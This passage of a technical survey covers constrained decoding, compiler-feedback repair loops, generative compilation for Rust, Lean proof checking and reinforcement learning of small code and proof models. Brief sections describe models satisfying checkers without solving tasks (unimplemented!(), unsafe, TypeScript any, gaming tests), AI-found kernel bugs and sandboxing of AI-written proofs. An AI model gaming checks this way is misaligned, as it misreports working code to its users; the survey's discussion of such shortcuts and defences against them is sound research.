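*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* treats retrying until a program compiles as functionally equivalent to constrained decoding. The two differ when the checker used for decoding is incomplete, because the official compiler would accept the `isPalindrome` program that the checker rejects.

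### Training the model to fit the checker

Biagiola and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict by training Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B to write code that the checker accepts. They used reinforcement learning on the problems where fewer than 10% of a model's programs had passed the checker, which made up about a quarter of each benchmark. The model wrote eight programs at a time and received a reward of 1 for each program that passed and 0 for each that failed. The table shows the percentage of correct programs at a temperature of 0.1.

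| Model and benchmark | No constraint, before | No constraint, after | Constrained, before | Constrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7 | 32.8 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4 | 48.5 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3 | 82.0 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5 | 80.1 | 70.1 | 76.3 |

After training, the share of unconstrained programs that passed the checker rose from 72% to 92% on HumanEval and from 73% to 88% on MBPP. Constrained models also ran out of tokens or time much less often. For Qwen, training recovered about half or more of the loss. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the gap closed almost entirely because the unconstrained model got worse. The reward did not depend on the tests, so a well-typed program with a useless helper function received the same reward as a correct one.

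Constrained decoding did not beat unconstrained decoding in any of the four cases. The evaluation also included the problems used for training, so the benefit on new problems may be smaller.

### The effect of one optional space

Biagiola and colleagues then started with a complete grammar for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and removed one feature at a time. The models had to write 100 documents from descriptions, ten times each, with a limit of 512 tokens or 60 seconds. They also added a newer model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of documents that matched the reference exactly.

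| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys, such as `a.b = 1` | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

With the complete grammar, the 2-billion-parameter model matched the reference more often than the 32-billion-parameter one. They scored nearly the same on a looser measure of similarity to the reference, at 81.6% and 80.2%.

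The complete grammar helped the small model most because more of its errors were syntactic. Without a constraint, 411 of its 1,000 documents were invalid, only 19 of them because of conflicting keys, which the grammar cannot detect. Qwen2.5 32B wrote 102 invalid documents, 66 of them with conflicting keys. The 80-billion-parameter model made almost no syntax errors, so the grammar had little to prevent.

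Forbidding comments or dotted keys did no harm, probably because the models rarely needed them for these tasks. Forbidding the space before the equals sign, so that the model had to write `foo= 1` instead of `foo = 1`, cut the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because the model failed to finish 97% of its documents. Of the 29 it did finish, 19 matched the reference, which is close to its usual rate. Most of the unfinished documents hit the time limit, as did 8% of documents generated without a constraint, so a longer limit might have reduced the loss.

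The damage depends on more than how many valid documents a grammar excludes. Forbidding all optional spaces excludes more than forbidding one, yet it did less harm to the smallest and largest models, likely because `foo=1` is a common style and `foo= 1` is rare. This does not explain why Qwen2.5 32B showed the opposite pattern.

Biagiola and colleagues consider three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those the language allows and those the checker accepts. They define alignment, the measure that gives their paper its title, as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. A weakness of this measure is that it counts every program equally, whereas the harm from rejecting valid programs seems to depend on how much probability the model gives them.

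### Using an incomplete checker

The safest approach is to use an incomplete checker only as a fallback, as Mündler and colleagues did. On HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1, about 8% of Gemma 2 2B's programs and 2% of Qwen2.5 32B's would need a second attempt. A plain retry is easier to set up and may work as well, so it is worth comparing the two.

Anyone who wants to constrain every program should first measure how much valid code the checker rejects. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for constrained decoding, distinguishes three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a format if it processes the format without an error, and empirical coverage if its outputs in a test are valid. It has true coverage only if it allows every valid output and no others. An engine can have perfect declared and empirical coverage and still block valid outputs. True coverage is hard to measure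 because the number of possible outputs is infinite.

A user can estimate how often the checker rejects a particular model's valid programs by running it on the model's unconstrained output, as Biagiola and colleagues did. Programs that pass the tests make the best sample, because the number of them that the checker rejects, divided by the total number of programs generated, estimates R, the most that the constraint can reduce the share of correct programs.

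A grammar should also allow the model's usual layout. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) compared JSON templates with fixed spacing and templates that let the model choose its own. The flexible templates gave more accurate answers but took much longer, because the model had to generate every space. If spacing is unlimited, a constrained model can go on writing spaces forever. According to Li and colleagues, the developers of Outlines allowed only a single space for this reason. A sensible compromise is to allow the model's usual spacing but limit its length.

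Letting the decoder backtrack can help when a mask blocks a name halfway through. In an example from *AdapTrack* (2025), the model is likely to write `matrix_rank`, but the valid name is `linalg.matrix_rank`. Ordinary masking accepts `matrix` and then forces an unlikely ending, while AdapTrack returns to the start of the name and lets the model choose again. Backtracking still cannot recover a valid program that the checker always rejects.

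Despite their results, Biagiola and colleagues recommend putting soundness before completeness, because only a sound checker guarantees that a finished program is valid. They would then extend the checker or train the model to reduce the conflict. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues put completeness first for Rust. The better choice depends on what happens to the code next. The game that Li and colleagues built runs each script immediately, so it needs a sound checker. Completeness matters more if a compiler will check the finished program anyway. The compiler can catch errors that an unsound checker missed, but it cannot restore a correct program that an incomplete checker kept the model from writing.

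## Compiler feedback: repair after generation and correction during it

An ordinary compiler accepts the whole language, so it would not have rejected the `isPalindrome` program. When it does reject a program, it reports the reason in an error message. Compiler-in-the-loop generation, in which the model revises its code in response to these messages, relies on both properties.

### The repair loop

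Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, describe a typical loop, which translates C into Rust:

1. The model receives the C code with a short request to translate it.
2. The Rust compiler and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code, check the result.
3. If they report errors, the system passes the messages to the model, which writes a new version.
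4. Once the code passes, a fuzzer runs the C and Rust versions on the same random inputs. If the results differ, the model receives the counterexample and tries again.
5. The loop stops when the fuzzer finds no difference within a time limit, or when the model has written five versions.

The fuzzer is a form of testing, and several of the studies below return test results along with compiler errors, so their gains are not due to the compiler alone.

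The stopping rule is essential for small models. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) let models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters keep revising programs that had already passed their tests. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter Llama broke 33 of its 76 correct programs. A Qwen model of the same size, trained specifically on code, broke 19 of 132. Almost every extra round broke more programs than it repaired, so the loop helped only if it stopped once a program passed its tests. If a compiler is the only check, the loop stops at the first program that compiles, whether or not it is correct.

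### Results from small to very large models

McAndrews ran all the models on a laptop and allowed up to three revisions per program. The feedback came from running the Python tests in the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs.

| Arrangement | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one attempt | 46.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B writes and revises | 57.3 | 67.0 |
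| Qwen2.5 1.5B writes, Llama 3.2 3B revises | 57.1 | 67.2 |
| Best pipeline found by automated search | 59.9 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, one attempt | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B writes and revises | 85.1 | 71.9 |

The automated search tried pipelines with up to three revision stages, different models and prompts, and an optional step in which a model analyses the error. The best pipeline used this step, but it solved only about four more of the 164 problems than the simple loop did, which is within the normal variation between runs. Using a smaller model instead of the 3-billion-parameter one to write the initial code made no difference as long as the larger model did the revising. The code-specialised model, with no feedback, beat every pipeline built from general-purpose models.

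The same tests provided the feedback and determined the score, an advantage that a programmer without a test suite would not have. McAndrews also did not compare revision with generating several new programs, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

Weiss and colleagues tested their loop on 50 C files, 30 of them unpublished code from the car industry. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and five runs per file, the chance of getting at least one Rust program that compiled rose from 88% without feedback to 98% after one round and 100% after three. The chance of also passing the fuzzer rose from 69% to 78% after one round, and further rounds added only one percentage point. Files of up to 500 tokens nearly always succeeded, while most files of more than 1,000 tokens failed.

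*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested two rounds of feedback in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust on six models, four of them open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Feedback consistently improved functional correctness, while adding an example input and output to the prompt helped only slightly. The smaller open models had particular trouble with Rust, which has less public code to learn from than Python or Java.

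ABAP, the language of SAP's business software, has even less training data. Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation*, adapted the HumanEval problems to ABAP and added 16 database tasks. The models received errors from SAP's syntax check and unit tests in up to five rounds. The table gives the percentage of attempts that had succeeded by each stage. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the share of initial failures that feedback repaired.

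| Model | No feedback | Two rounds | Five rounds | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 20.8 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.0 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.7 | 17.9 | 20.9 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.1 | 20.1 | 29.3 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.4 | 26.3 | 46.2 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1 | 52.8 | 74.7 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 58.7 | 77.1 | 72 |

One passage of the paper gives GPT-5's score after two rounds as 52.78%, but the paper's table lists that figure for Claude. An eighth model, Codestral 22B, scored zero in every round because it kept mixing explanations with its code despite the feedback.

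### Do weak or strong models gain more?

Weak models have more errors to repair, so even a modest repair rate can multiply their scores. But in the ABAP study, the strong models repaired a much larger share of their failures, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 20B grew from 16 to 48 points.

Weiss and colleagues found the opposite when they compared GPT-4o mini with Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters. In a single run without feedback, GPT-4o mini's success rate was about 50% higher than Phi-4's. With feedback, it was only 13% higher. When each model had four to eleven runs per file, Phi-4 with feedback had the higher success rate.

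The difficulty of the tasks probably explains the difference. Most of the C files were short, and the three models in that comparison translated 46 of the 50 between them. If a weaker model is capable of a task, feedback can help it correct the small errors that made it fail. In ABAP, a model has to learn many of the language's rules from the error messages, which requires more ability.

A good first attempt does not guarantee that a model uses feedback well. Qwen3-Coder started ten points ahead of GPT-OSS 120B in ABAP and finished 25 points behind. Wallraven and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models can reproduce basic ABAP but make little use of the compiler messages. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the general-purpose Llama and the code-specialised Qwen each repaired about 20% of their HumanEval failures. On MBPP, Llama repaired 18% and Qwen 9%.

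### An explanation in place of a ban

A mask prevents an error without telling the model what was wrong. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues illustrate the problem with an unfinished Rust function that removes the header from a log message (slightly simplified here):

```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..8];
    msg.drain(..8);
    let prio = tag.
```

The variable `tag` refers to the first eight bytes of `msg` without copying them, which Rust calls borrowing. The next line deletes those bytes. Rust does not allow a program to change a value while a reference to it will still be used, so the deletion is legal unless `tag` is used later. In the last line, the letters `tag` could be the start of a longer name until the full stop shows that they refer to the variable, which makes the error unavoidable.

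A perfect mask for Rust, which nobody has built, would block the full stop. The model would then have to extend `tag` into another name, such as that of a function it has yet to define. It could not change the second line, where the mistake lies. The compiler's error message shows where the program borrows the text, changes it and uses the reference again. A model that can revise its code may use this information to store a copy instead, by writing `let tag = msg[..8].to_string();`.

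Zhou and colleagues measured how much the error message contributes. Their system, which also translates C into Rust, checks the code during generation and deletes faulty parts. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it produced Rust that compiled for 85% of 100 programs. When the system deleted faulty code without passing on the error message, the rate fell to 74%. On the first complete attempt alone, the rate fell from 44% to 21%. The gap between 85% and 74% understates the value of messages, because the model still received them whenever a complete program failed.

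Repeated attempts without compiler error messages are a poor substitute for repair with them. On 200 C programs, up to 32 independent attempts per program produced a compiling translation in 44.5% of cases, while repairing finished programs using error messages achieved 72.3% on the full set of 300. For translation from JavaScript to TypeScript, the success rate stayed at 7% however many attempts the model made, apparently because it kept leaving out the same type annotations.

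### Running the compiler on an unfinished program

Generative compilation, which Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues introduced in July 2026, delivers such a message while the model is still writing. For the function above, it works as follows:

1. The model's output streams to a checker as plain text.
2. The checker turns the partial program into a complete one. It keeps the finished lines, reduces the unfinished line to a simple use of `tag`, inserts a placeholder for the text that the function must return, and adds the closing brace:

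```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..8];
    msg.drain(..8);
    &tag;
    hole_val()
}
```

3. The ordinary Rust compiler checks this program and reports the borrowing error.
4. The checker translates the error's location back to the model's own text. It discards errors that come only from the inserted code.
5. The system interrupts the model and restarts it with the partial program and the error message. The model then writes the version that stores a copy.

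The compiler runs alongside the model, which keeps generating text during each check. When a check finishes, the compiler moves on to the newest version of the text. The model may write a few more tokens before an error message arrives, and the restart discards them.

The checker drops every requirement that later code might satisfy, because a false alarm would make the model discard good code. For example, the placeholder `hole_val()` can take any type, so it never causes a type error.

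Loops need a different technique because the body of an unfinished loop may give away a value that the next pass will need. The compiler would reject this code, even though the model might still replace the value before the end of the body. The checker therefore ends the unfinished body with a command that aborts the program, so no second pass can follow and the compiler doesn't report an error.

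The checker also ignores errors about undefined names until the file is complete, since the model may define them further down. It therefore misses some dead ends during generation, such as invented function names. The final compilation does report undefined names.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues replayed 961 faulty files to measure how late the checker reports errors. The median delay was three lines past the place that the compiler flags in the finished file. The average was 28 lines because some errors took far longer to detect. In the quarter of cases with the longest delays, 90% of the errors involved names or functions that the model could still have defined.

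For a simplified version of Rust, the team proved in Lean that the checker never rejects code that can still be completed. They also proved that it catches every dead end if it runs directly after a complete statement. For real Rust, they argue the point feature by feature and rely on tests. The component that completes the partial programs has about 5,000 lines of code.

### What the earlier feedback added

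The experiments covered seven models and two tasks. UpdatedAPI consists of 30 small programs that use recently changed Rust libraries, so models tend to write outdated function calls. Translation consists of 20 C libraries chosen because both GPT 5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 had failed to translate them unaided, so the selection itself lowers these two models' scores without feedback. Each model attempted each program and library twice.

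The models received only compiler messages as feedback. On UpdatedAPI, they could read the tests in the prompt, but the system ran those tests only to score the finished programs. "After" means ordinary feedback on finished programs. "During" means up to ten restarts with generative compilation, followed by ordinary feedback if the program still did not compile. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the tests.

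| Model | UpdatedAPI, none | After | During | Translation, none | After | During |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 32.0 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 35.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 23.7 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 36.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 23.7 | 39.9 | 53.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 25.4 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
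| Qwen 3.5 397B | 26.7 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 23.2 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.0 | 48.3 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 30.3 | 33.3 |

Ordinary feedback accounts for most of the improvement. It cut the average share of programs that did not compile from 65.9% to 20.7%, and generative compilation reduced it to 13.1%. The effect on functional correctness was usually small, apart from large gains for GLM on UpdatedAPI and Kimi on Translation. UpdatedAPI has only 60 programs per model, so the difference between 85.0% and 86.7% is one program.

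On UpdatedAPI, ordinary feedback raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen's score from 10.0% to 48.3%, higher than any other model scored without feedback, including Opus at 43.3%. But with the same kind of feedback, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen reached 68.3% and Opus reached 85.0%. The 9B model also repaired a smaller share of its initial failures (43%) than the 397B model (57%) or Opus (74%).

Generative compilation did not clearly improve the 9B model's code. The model's score fell on UpdatedAPI and rose on Translation, but neither difference was statistically significant. The share of its programs that did not compile barely changed. However, generative compilation did shorten the average run on Translation from 879 seconds to 357.

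After a restart, the small model often wrote the same faulty beginning again. It used up its ten early restarts in 41% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for the 397B model and 2% for GPT 5.3 Codex. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues suggest that weaker models are unfamiliar with error messages about unfinished code, and that training on such messages might help.

### Going back only as far as necessary

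Zhou and colleagues' system keeps more of the existing code because it deletes only the text written after the last successful check. A model that tends to repeat itself therefore has less to rewrite, but the cause of the error may be in the code the system keeps.

In one example, a Rust program calls `consume(message)` and later prints `message`. The call hands the message over to another function, so the program may no longer use it. The compiler reports no error until the print statement, but rewriting that statement does not fix the error. If the same error recurs, the system deletes the whole enclosing block or function, so that the model can change the earlier call to `consume(message.clone())` and keep the original. After a fixed number of failures at the same place, the system stops and lets the model start a new version with the error messages.

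In the main tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 translated 300 programs from C into Rust and converted 150 JavaScript programs into TypeScript by adding type annotations. The table gives the percentage that passed the compiler and, for TypeScript, a linter that requires annotations.

| Method | C to Rust | JavaScript to TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| One attempt with checks during generation | 47.0 | 21.3 |
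| Repeated repair of finished programs | 72.3 | 33.3 |
| Repeated repair with checks during generation | 82.0 | 46.0 |

Both repair methods had the same limit on generated tokens, and the one with checks during generation used fewer on average. But its Rust programs were not correct more often. Only 8.3% behaved like the original C program in every test, compared with 9.3% under ordinary repair, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About nine out of ten translations that compiled therefore behaved differently from the original. The model received no feedback about behaviour, so nothing prompted it to correct these differences.

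The 4B model with checks during generation also remained behind a larger model. On the first 100 C programs, its code compiled in 85% of cases, compared with 92% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 with ordinary repair and 97% for the same Qwen3 with the additional checks. Another small model, Gemma 4 E4B, already reached 93.5% on C to Rust with ordinary repair, and the checks did not improve its final result.

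### Where loops stall

A repair loop can stall because the error message describes a symptom but not its cause. In the study by McAndrews, the models repaired 50 to 67% of HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name, which the error report identifies, but 4 to 24% of those where the report showed only that a result was wrong. Compiler messages are usually more specific, but the flagged line may not be the one that needs changing, as with the print statement above.

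Too many messages can also hide the cause, since one early mistake may trigger many later errors. In the generative compilation study, reports on finished files contained 14 different errors on average, and some translations produced several hundred. Reports on unfinished files contained between five and six.

In other cases the message is clear and the model still repeats the mistake. On two HumanEval problems, every model that McAndrews tested kept using the same non-existent name, although the error report identified it each time. The ABAP results suggest that some tasks are beyond a model's ability, because after five rounds GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had usually solved a given task in either more than 90% of their attempts or at most 10%.

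A stalled repair loop is not worth continuing for long. Weiss and colleagues found that after the first round of feedback, starting again from the original C code was often a better use of tokens than another repair. Later rounds can still help in other settings, though. GPT-5 gained about three points in its fifth round of ABAP feedback.

A model can also satisfy the compiler without solving the problem. In Rust, a function containing only `unimplemented!()` normally compiles whatever its return type, but crashes when called. An `unsafe` block allows operations whose safety the compiler does not check. In TypeScript, labeling a value `any` switches off most type checks for it. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues forbade `unsafe` and changes to function signatures in their prompts, and tests would have caught an unimplemented function. The TypeScript programs in Zhou and colleagues' study had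 no tests, and an explicit `any` counts as an annotation even under the compiler's strict settings, so the 46% success rate does not show how many annotations were useful. Returning test results as well as compiler errors makes such shortcuts harder, although models can also game tests.

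## Proof checkers, and training small models on a verifier's verdicts

A proof checker can give a stronger guarantee than tests, but the model has to write a proof, and most models are much worse at writing proofs than code. Much of the work with small models therefore goes into training them on the checker's verdicts.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof checker in one. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. This theorem turns a proof `h` of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p":

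```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. `h.2`, the second half of `h`, is a proof of q, and `h.1`, the first half, is a proof of p. The angle brackets join them into the required proof of "q and p". If a model wrote `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, Lean would reject it because it has a proof of p where the statement requires a proof of q.

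Longer proofs mostly use tactics, which are commands such as "split this goal in two" or "simplify both sides". According to Lean's reference manual, a tactic produces an expression like the one above, which then goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks such expressions. Tactics and the model that chooses them may have bugs, but any expression they produce must still pass the kernel's check.

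The kernel's check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. A reader can therefore accept a proof from a small model, or from a random guesser, on the same terms as one from a mathematician. The reader still has to trust the kernel and the axioms, and check that the statement is the intended one.

That trust needed more justification in 2026, when AI systems became good at finding bugs in the kernel. The usual defence is to run several independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), also describes a kernel that comes with a proof of its consistency. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that builds the kernel. Joachim Breitner, who supervised this work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try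 to exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to.

A proof file can also run code while Lean compiles it, and this code could tamper with the statement or the computer. Lean's manual therefore advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. The user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file.
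2. Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox and exports the finished expression as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, one or more kernels check the exported proof, and comparator confirms that it proves the user's statement.

These tools were tested at large scale on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the proof, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several kernels accepted it, one of them in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann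 Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge had worked with Claude, a frontier model, so the proof is not evidence of what small models can do.

### Learning from verdicts

A checker can score any number of attempts without human help, which makes it a convenient source of rewards for reinforcement learning. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. One round looks like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same task.
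2. The verifier checks each one. An attempt that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to the next task.

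If r(i) is the reward of attempt i, m the group's average and s its standard deviation, the advantage is

A(i) = (r(i) − m) / s.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. Then m is 0.25 and s is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update pushes, so a rare success counts for more than a common one:

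| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If no attempt passes, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change, even if one attempt was a single line short of a valid proof and the others were nonsense. The weights also stay the same if all eight attempts pass. (In practice, a tiny constant added to s avoids dividing by zero.)

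Groups without a pass are a particular problem for small models, which fail more often. If a model solves a task with probability p per attempt, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^8. This is 10% when p is 25%, 43% when p is 10%, and 92% when p is 1%.

### Getting a signal from failed attempts

One remedy is to choose tasks of the right difficulty. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used only problems that the model solved in some attempts, but in no more than 75% of them. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept problems that the model solved in one to five of eight attempts. Both teams first fine-tuned their models on existing proofs so that the models could solve some problems before reinforcement learning began. Lin and colleagues also made easier problems from failed proofs. They extracted the goals that each proof had left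 open and added them to the training set along with their negations, since an extracted goal may be false.

Partial credit is another remedy. It suits languages such as Dafny, in which the programmer writes a specification next to the code and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. This method finds the largest number in an array:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
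  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification, which is that no element is larger than `m` if the array is not empty. The `invariant` lines state facts that hold before every pass through the loop, and the verifier needs them for its proof. Without the second invariant, the verifier cannot prove the `ensures` line, even though the code is correct.

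Dafny's verifier splits the proof into many small obligations, for example that `a[i]` never reads past the end of the array, and reports which ones it could not prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* scores each attempt by taking a weighted average of the share of obligations proved in each category. When the model has to write both code and proof, the promised results have a weight of 1 and safety obligations a weight of 0.5. Failed attempts can therefore get different scores. An attempt that proves one of two promised results and three of four safety obligations scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75)/1.5 = 0.58, while one that proves only the four safety obligations scores 0.33. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, and a separate audit penalises attempts that alter the specification or assume what they should prove.

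On Dafny programs held out from training, this partial-credit reward raised the success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. A pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings reached 71.0%, and fine-tuning on reference proofs lowered the rate to 53.2%. The comparison shows the value of partial credit. Models of every size in the study improved, but because they ranged from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, these figures don't show what a small model can achieve.

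*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses a coarser form of partial credit for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first tests whether the program compiles with verification switched off, and only then checks the proof. *Re:Form* (2025) has the model write the specification for existing code and rewards it if the verifier finds that the two agree.

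### Small provers against larger ones

The clearest results for small models come from mathematics. The test set of MiniF2F, a standard benchmark, has 244 problems from high-school competitions, stated in Lean. Researchers usually report pass@k with a large k. For ordinary code, this can overstate what a user gets, because the user may be unable to tell which of the k programs is correct, but in Lean the checker identifies the valid proof.

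| Model | Parameters | 32 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) |

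With 32 attempts each, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel model beat a DeepSeek model more than 80 times its size by about five problems. The 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras model, released in June 2026, beat the same DeepSeek model by about nine. In October, *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) still chose the Pythagoras model as a base because it was strong for its size. Small models have improved quickly. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a 7-billion-parameter model from July 2024 that solved 46.3% with 64 attempts.

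Within each family, the larger model still performs better. Training the small provers also relied a good deal on large models. Goedel's first training proofs came from the two DeepSeek models in the table, including the one with 671 billion parameters. Leang and colleagues took proofs from the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model and used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to write some of the simpler problems. In both projects, Lean filtered the teacher models' output, so the student models learned mainly from correct proofs. This may be partly why they could outperform a teacher.

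In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt a prover from scratch on a modest budget, without starting from a large pretrained model. The prover solved 50.8% of MiniF2F with 16 attempts.

Leang and colleagues saw only modest gains from reinforcement learning over fine-tuning on verified proofs, and suggest that the fine-tuned model had already learned most of what it could from the rewards. Lin and colleagues found that longer training kept improving the first attempt but made the attempts more alike, which reduces the benefit of making many. They partly restored the variety by averaging the trained model's weights with earlier ones. In these projects, Lean's verdicts seem to have mattered at least as much for selecting training proofs as for rewarding the model.

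The number of attempts also affects how much computation each problem takes. On a harder benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras model used an average of about 18,700 tokens per attempt, so 32 attempts would take about 600,000 tokens per problem and 2,048 attempts about 38 million.

A high score on MiniF2F may partly reflect familiarity with its problems. Leang and colleagues therefore altered the problems, for example by changing numbers or generalising the statement, and every model they tested scored lower. The 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras model dropped to 83.2% and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model to 83.6%. Pythagoras had an advantage because its training data included similarly altered problems.

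Small provers remain far behind the leading systems on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model solved 25 of 660 problems with 256 attempts, the best result for that size in April 2026. The 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras model solved 93 of 672. By September, five systems had solved all 672, according to leaderboard data in *Numina Fuse* (2026). Logical Intelligence reports in *Aleph prover* that its system, one of the five, spent an average of six hours and $74 on each problem.

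### Proofs about programs

Proving a program correct differs from competition mathematics because each program defines its own functions, and no library has theorems about them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to split a correctness statement into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it, and then to prove each one.

The reward for splitting a goal into lemmas depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal, which gives a graded signal before any lemma has been proved. Difficulty is measured by the number of operators in a statement. For example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. A formula that stays close to the harder lemma's count combines these into about 8.3 (with its smoothing parameter set to 1), so the reward is 1 − 8.3/18 = 0.54. The reward is zero if Lean cannot derive the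 goal from the lemmas, or if random testing finds a case in which a lemma is false.

The model proved 62.0% of 427 programs correct, compared with about 24% for the best of the other systems, which included GPT-5.2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But the comparison was uneven. The general-purpose models among those systems had to write each proof in one pass, although they had 128 tries, while the small model worked in steps and received Lean's error messages. It had also learned from more than 400,000 examples generated with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Reinforcement learning again improved results only modestly.

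### A repair model with half a billion parameters

Most programming languages have no proofs to learn from, but they have parsers and type checkers. *SLMFix* (Fu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used such tools to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair code written by other models. It focused mainly on Ansible, a computer-configuration language with little public training data. If a validator finds an error in a program, the small model receives the request, the program and the error messages, and writes a corrected version.

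The reward combines the validator's verdict with the program's similarity to a reference solution:

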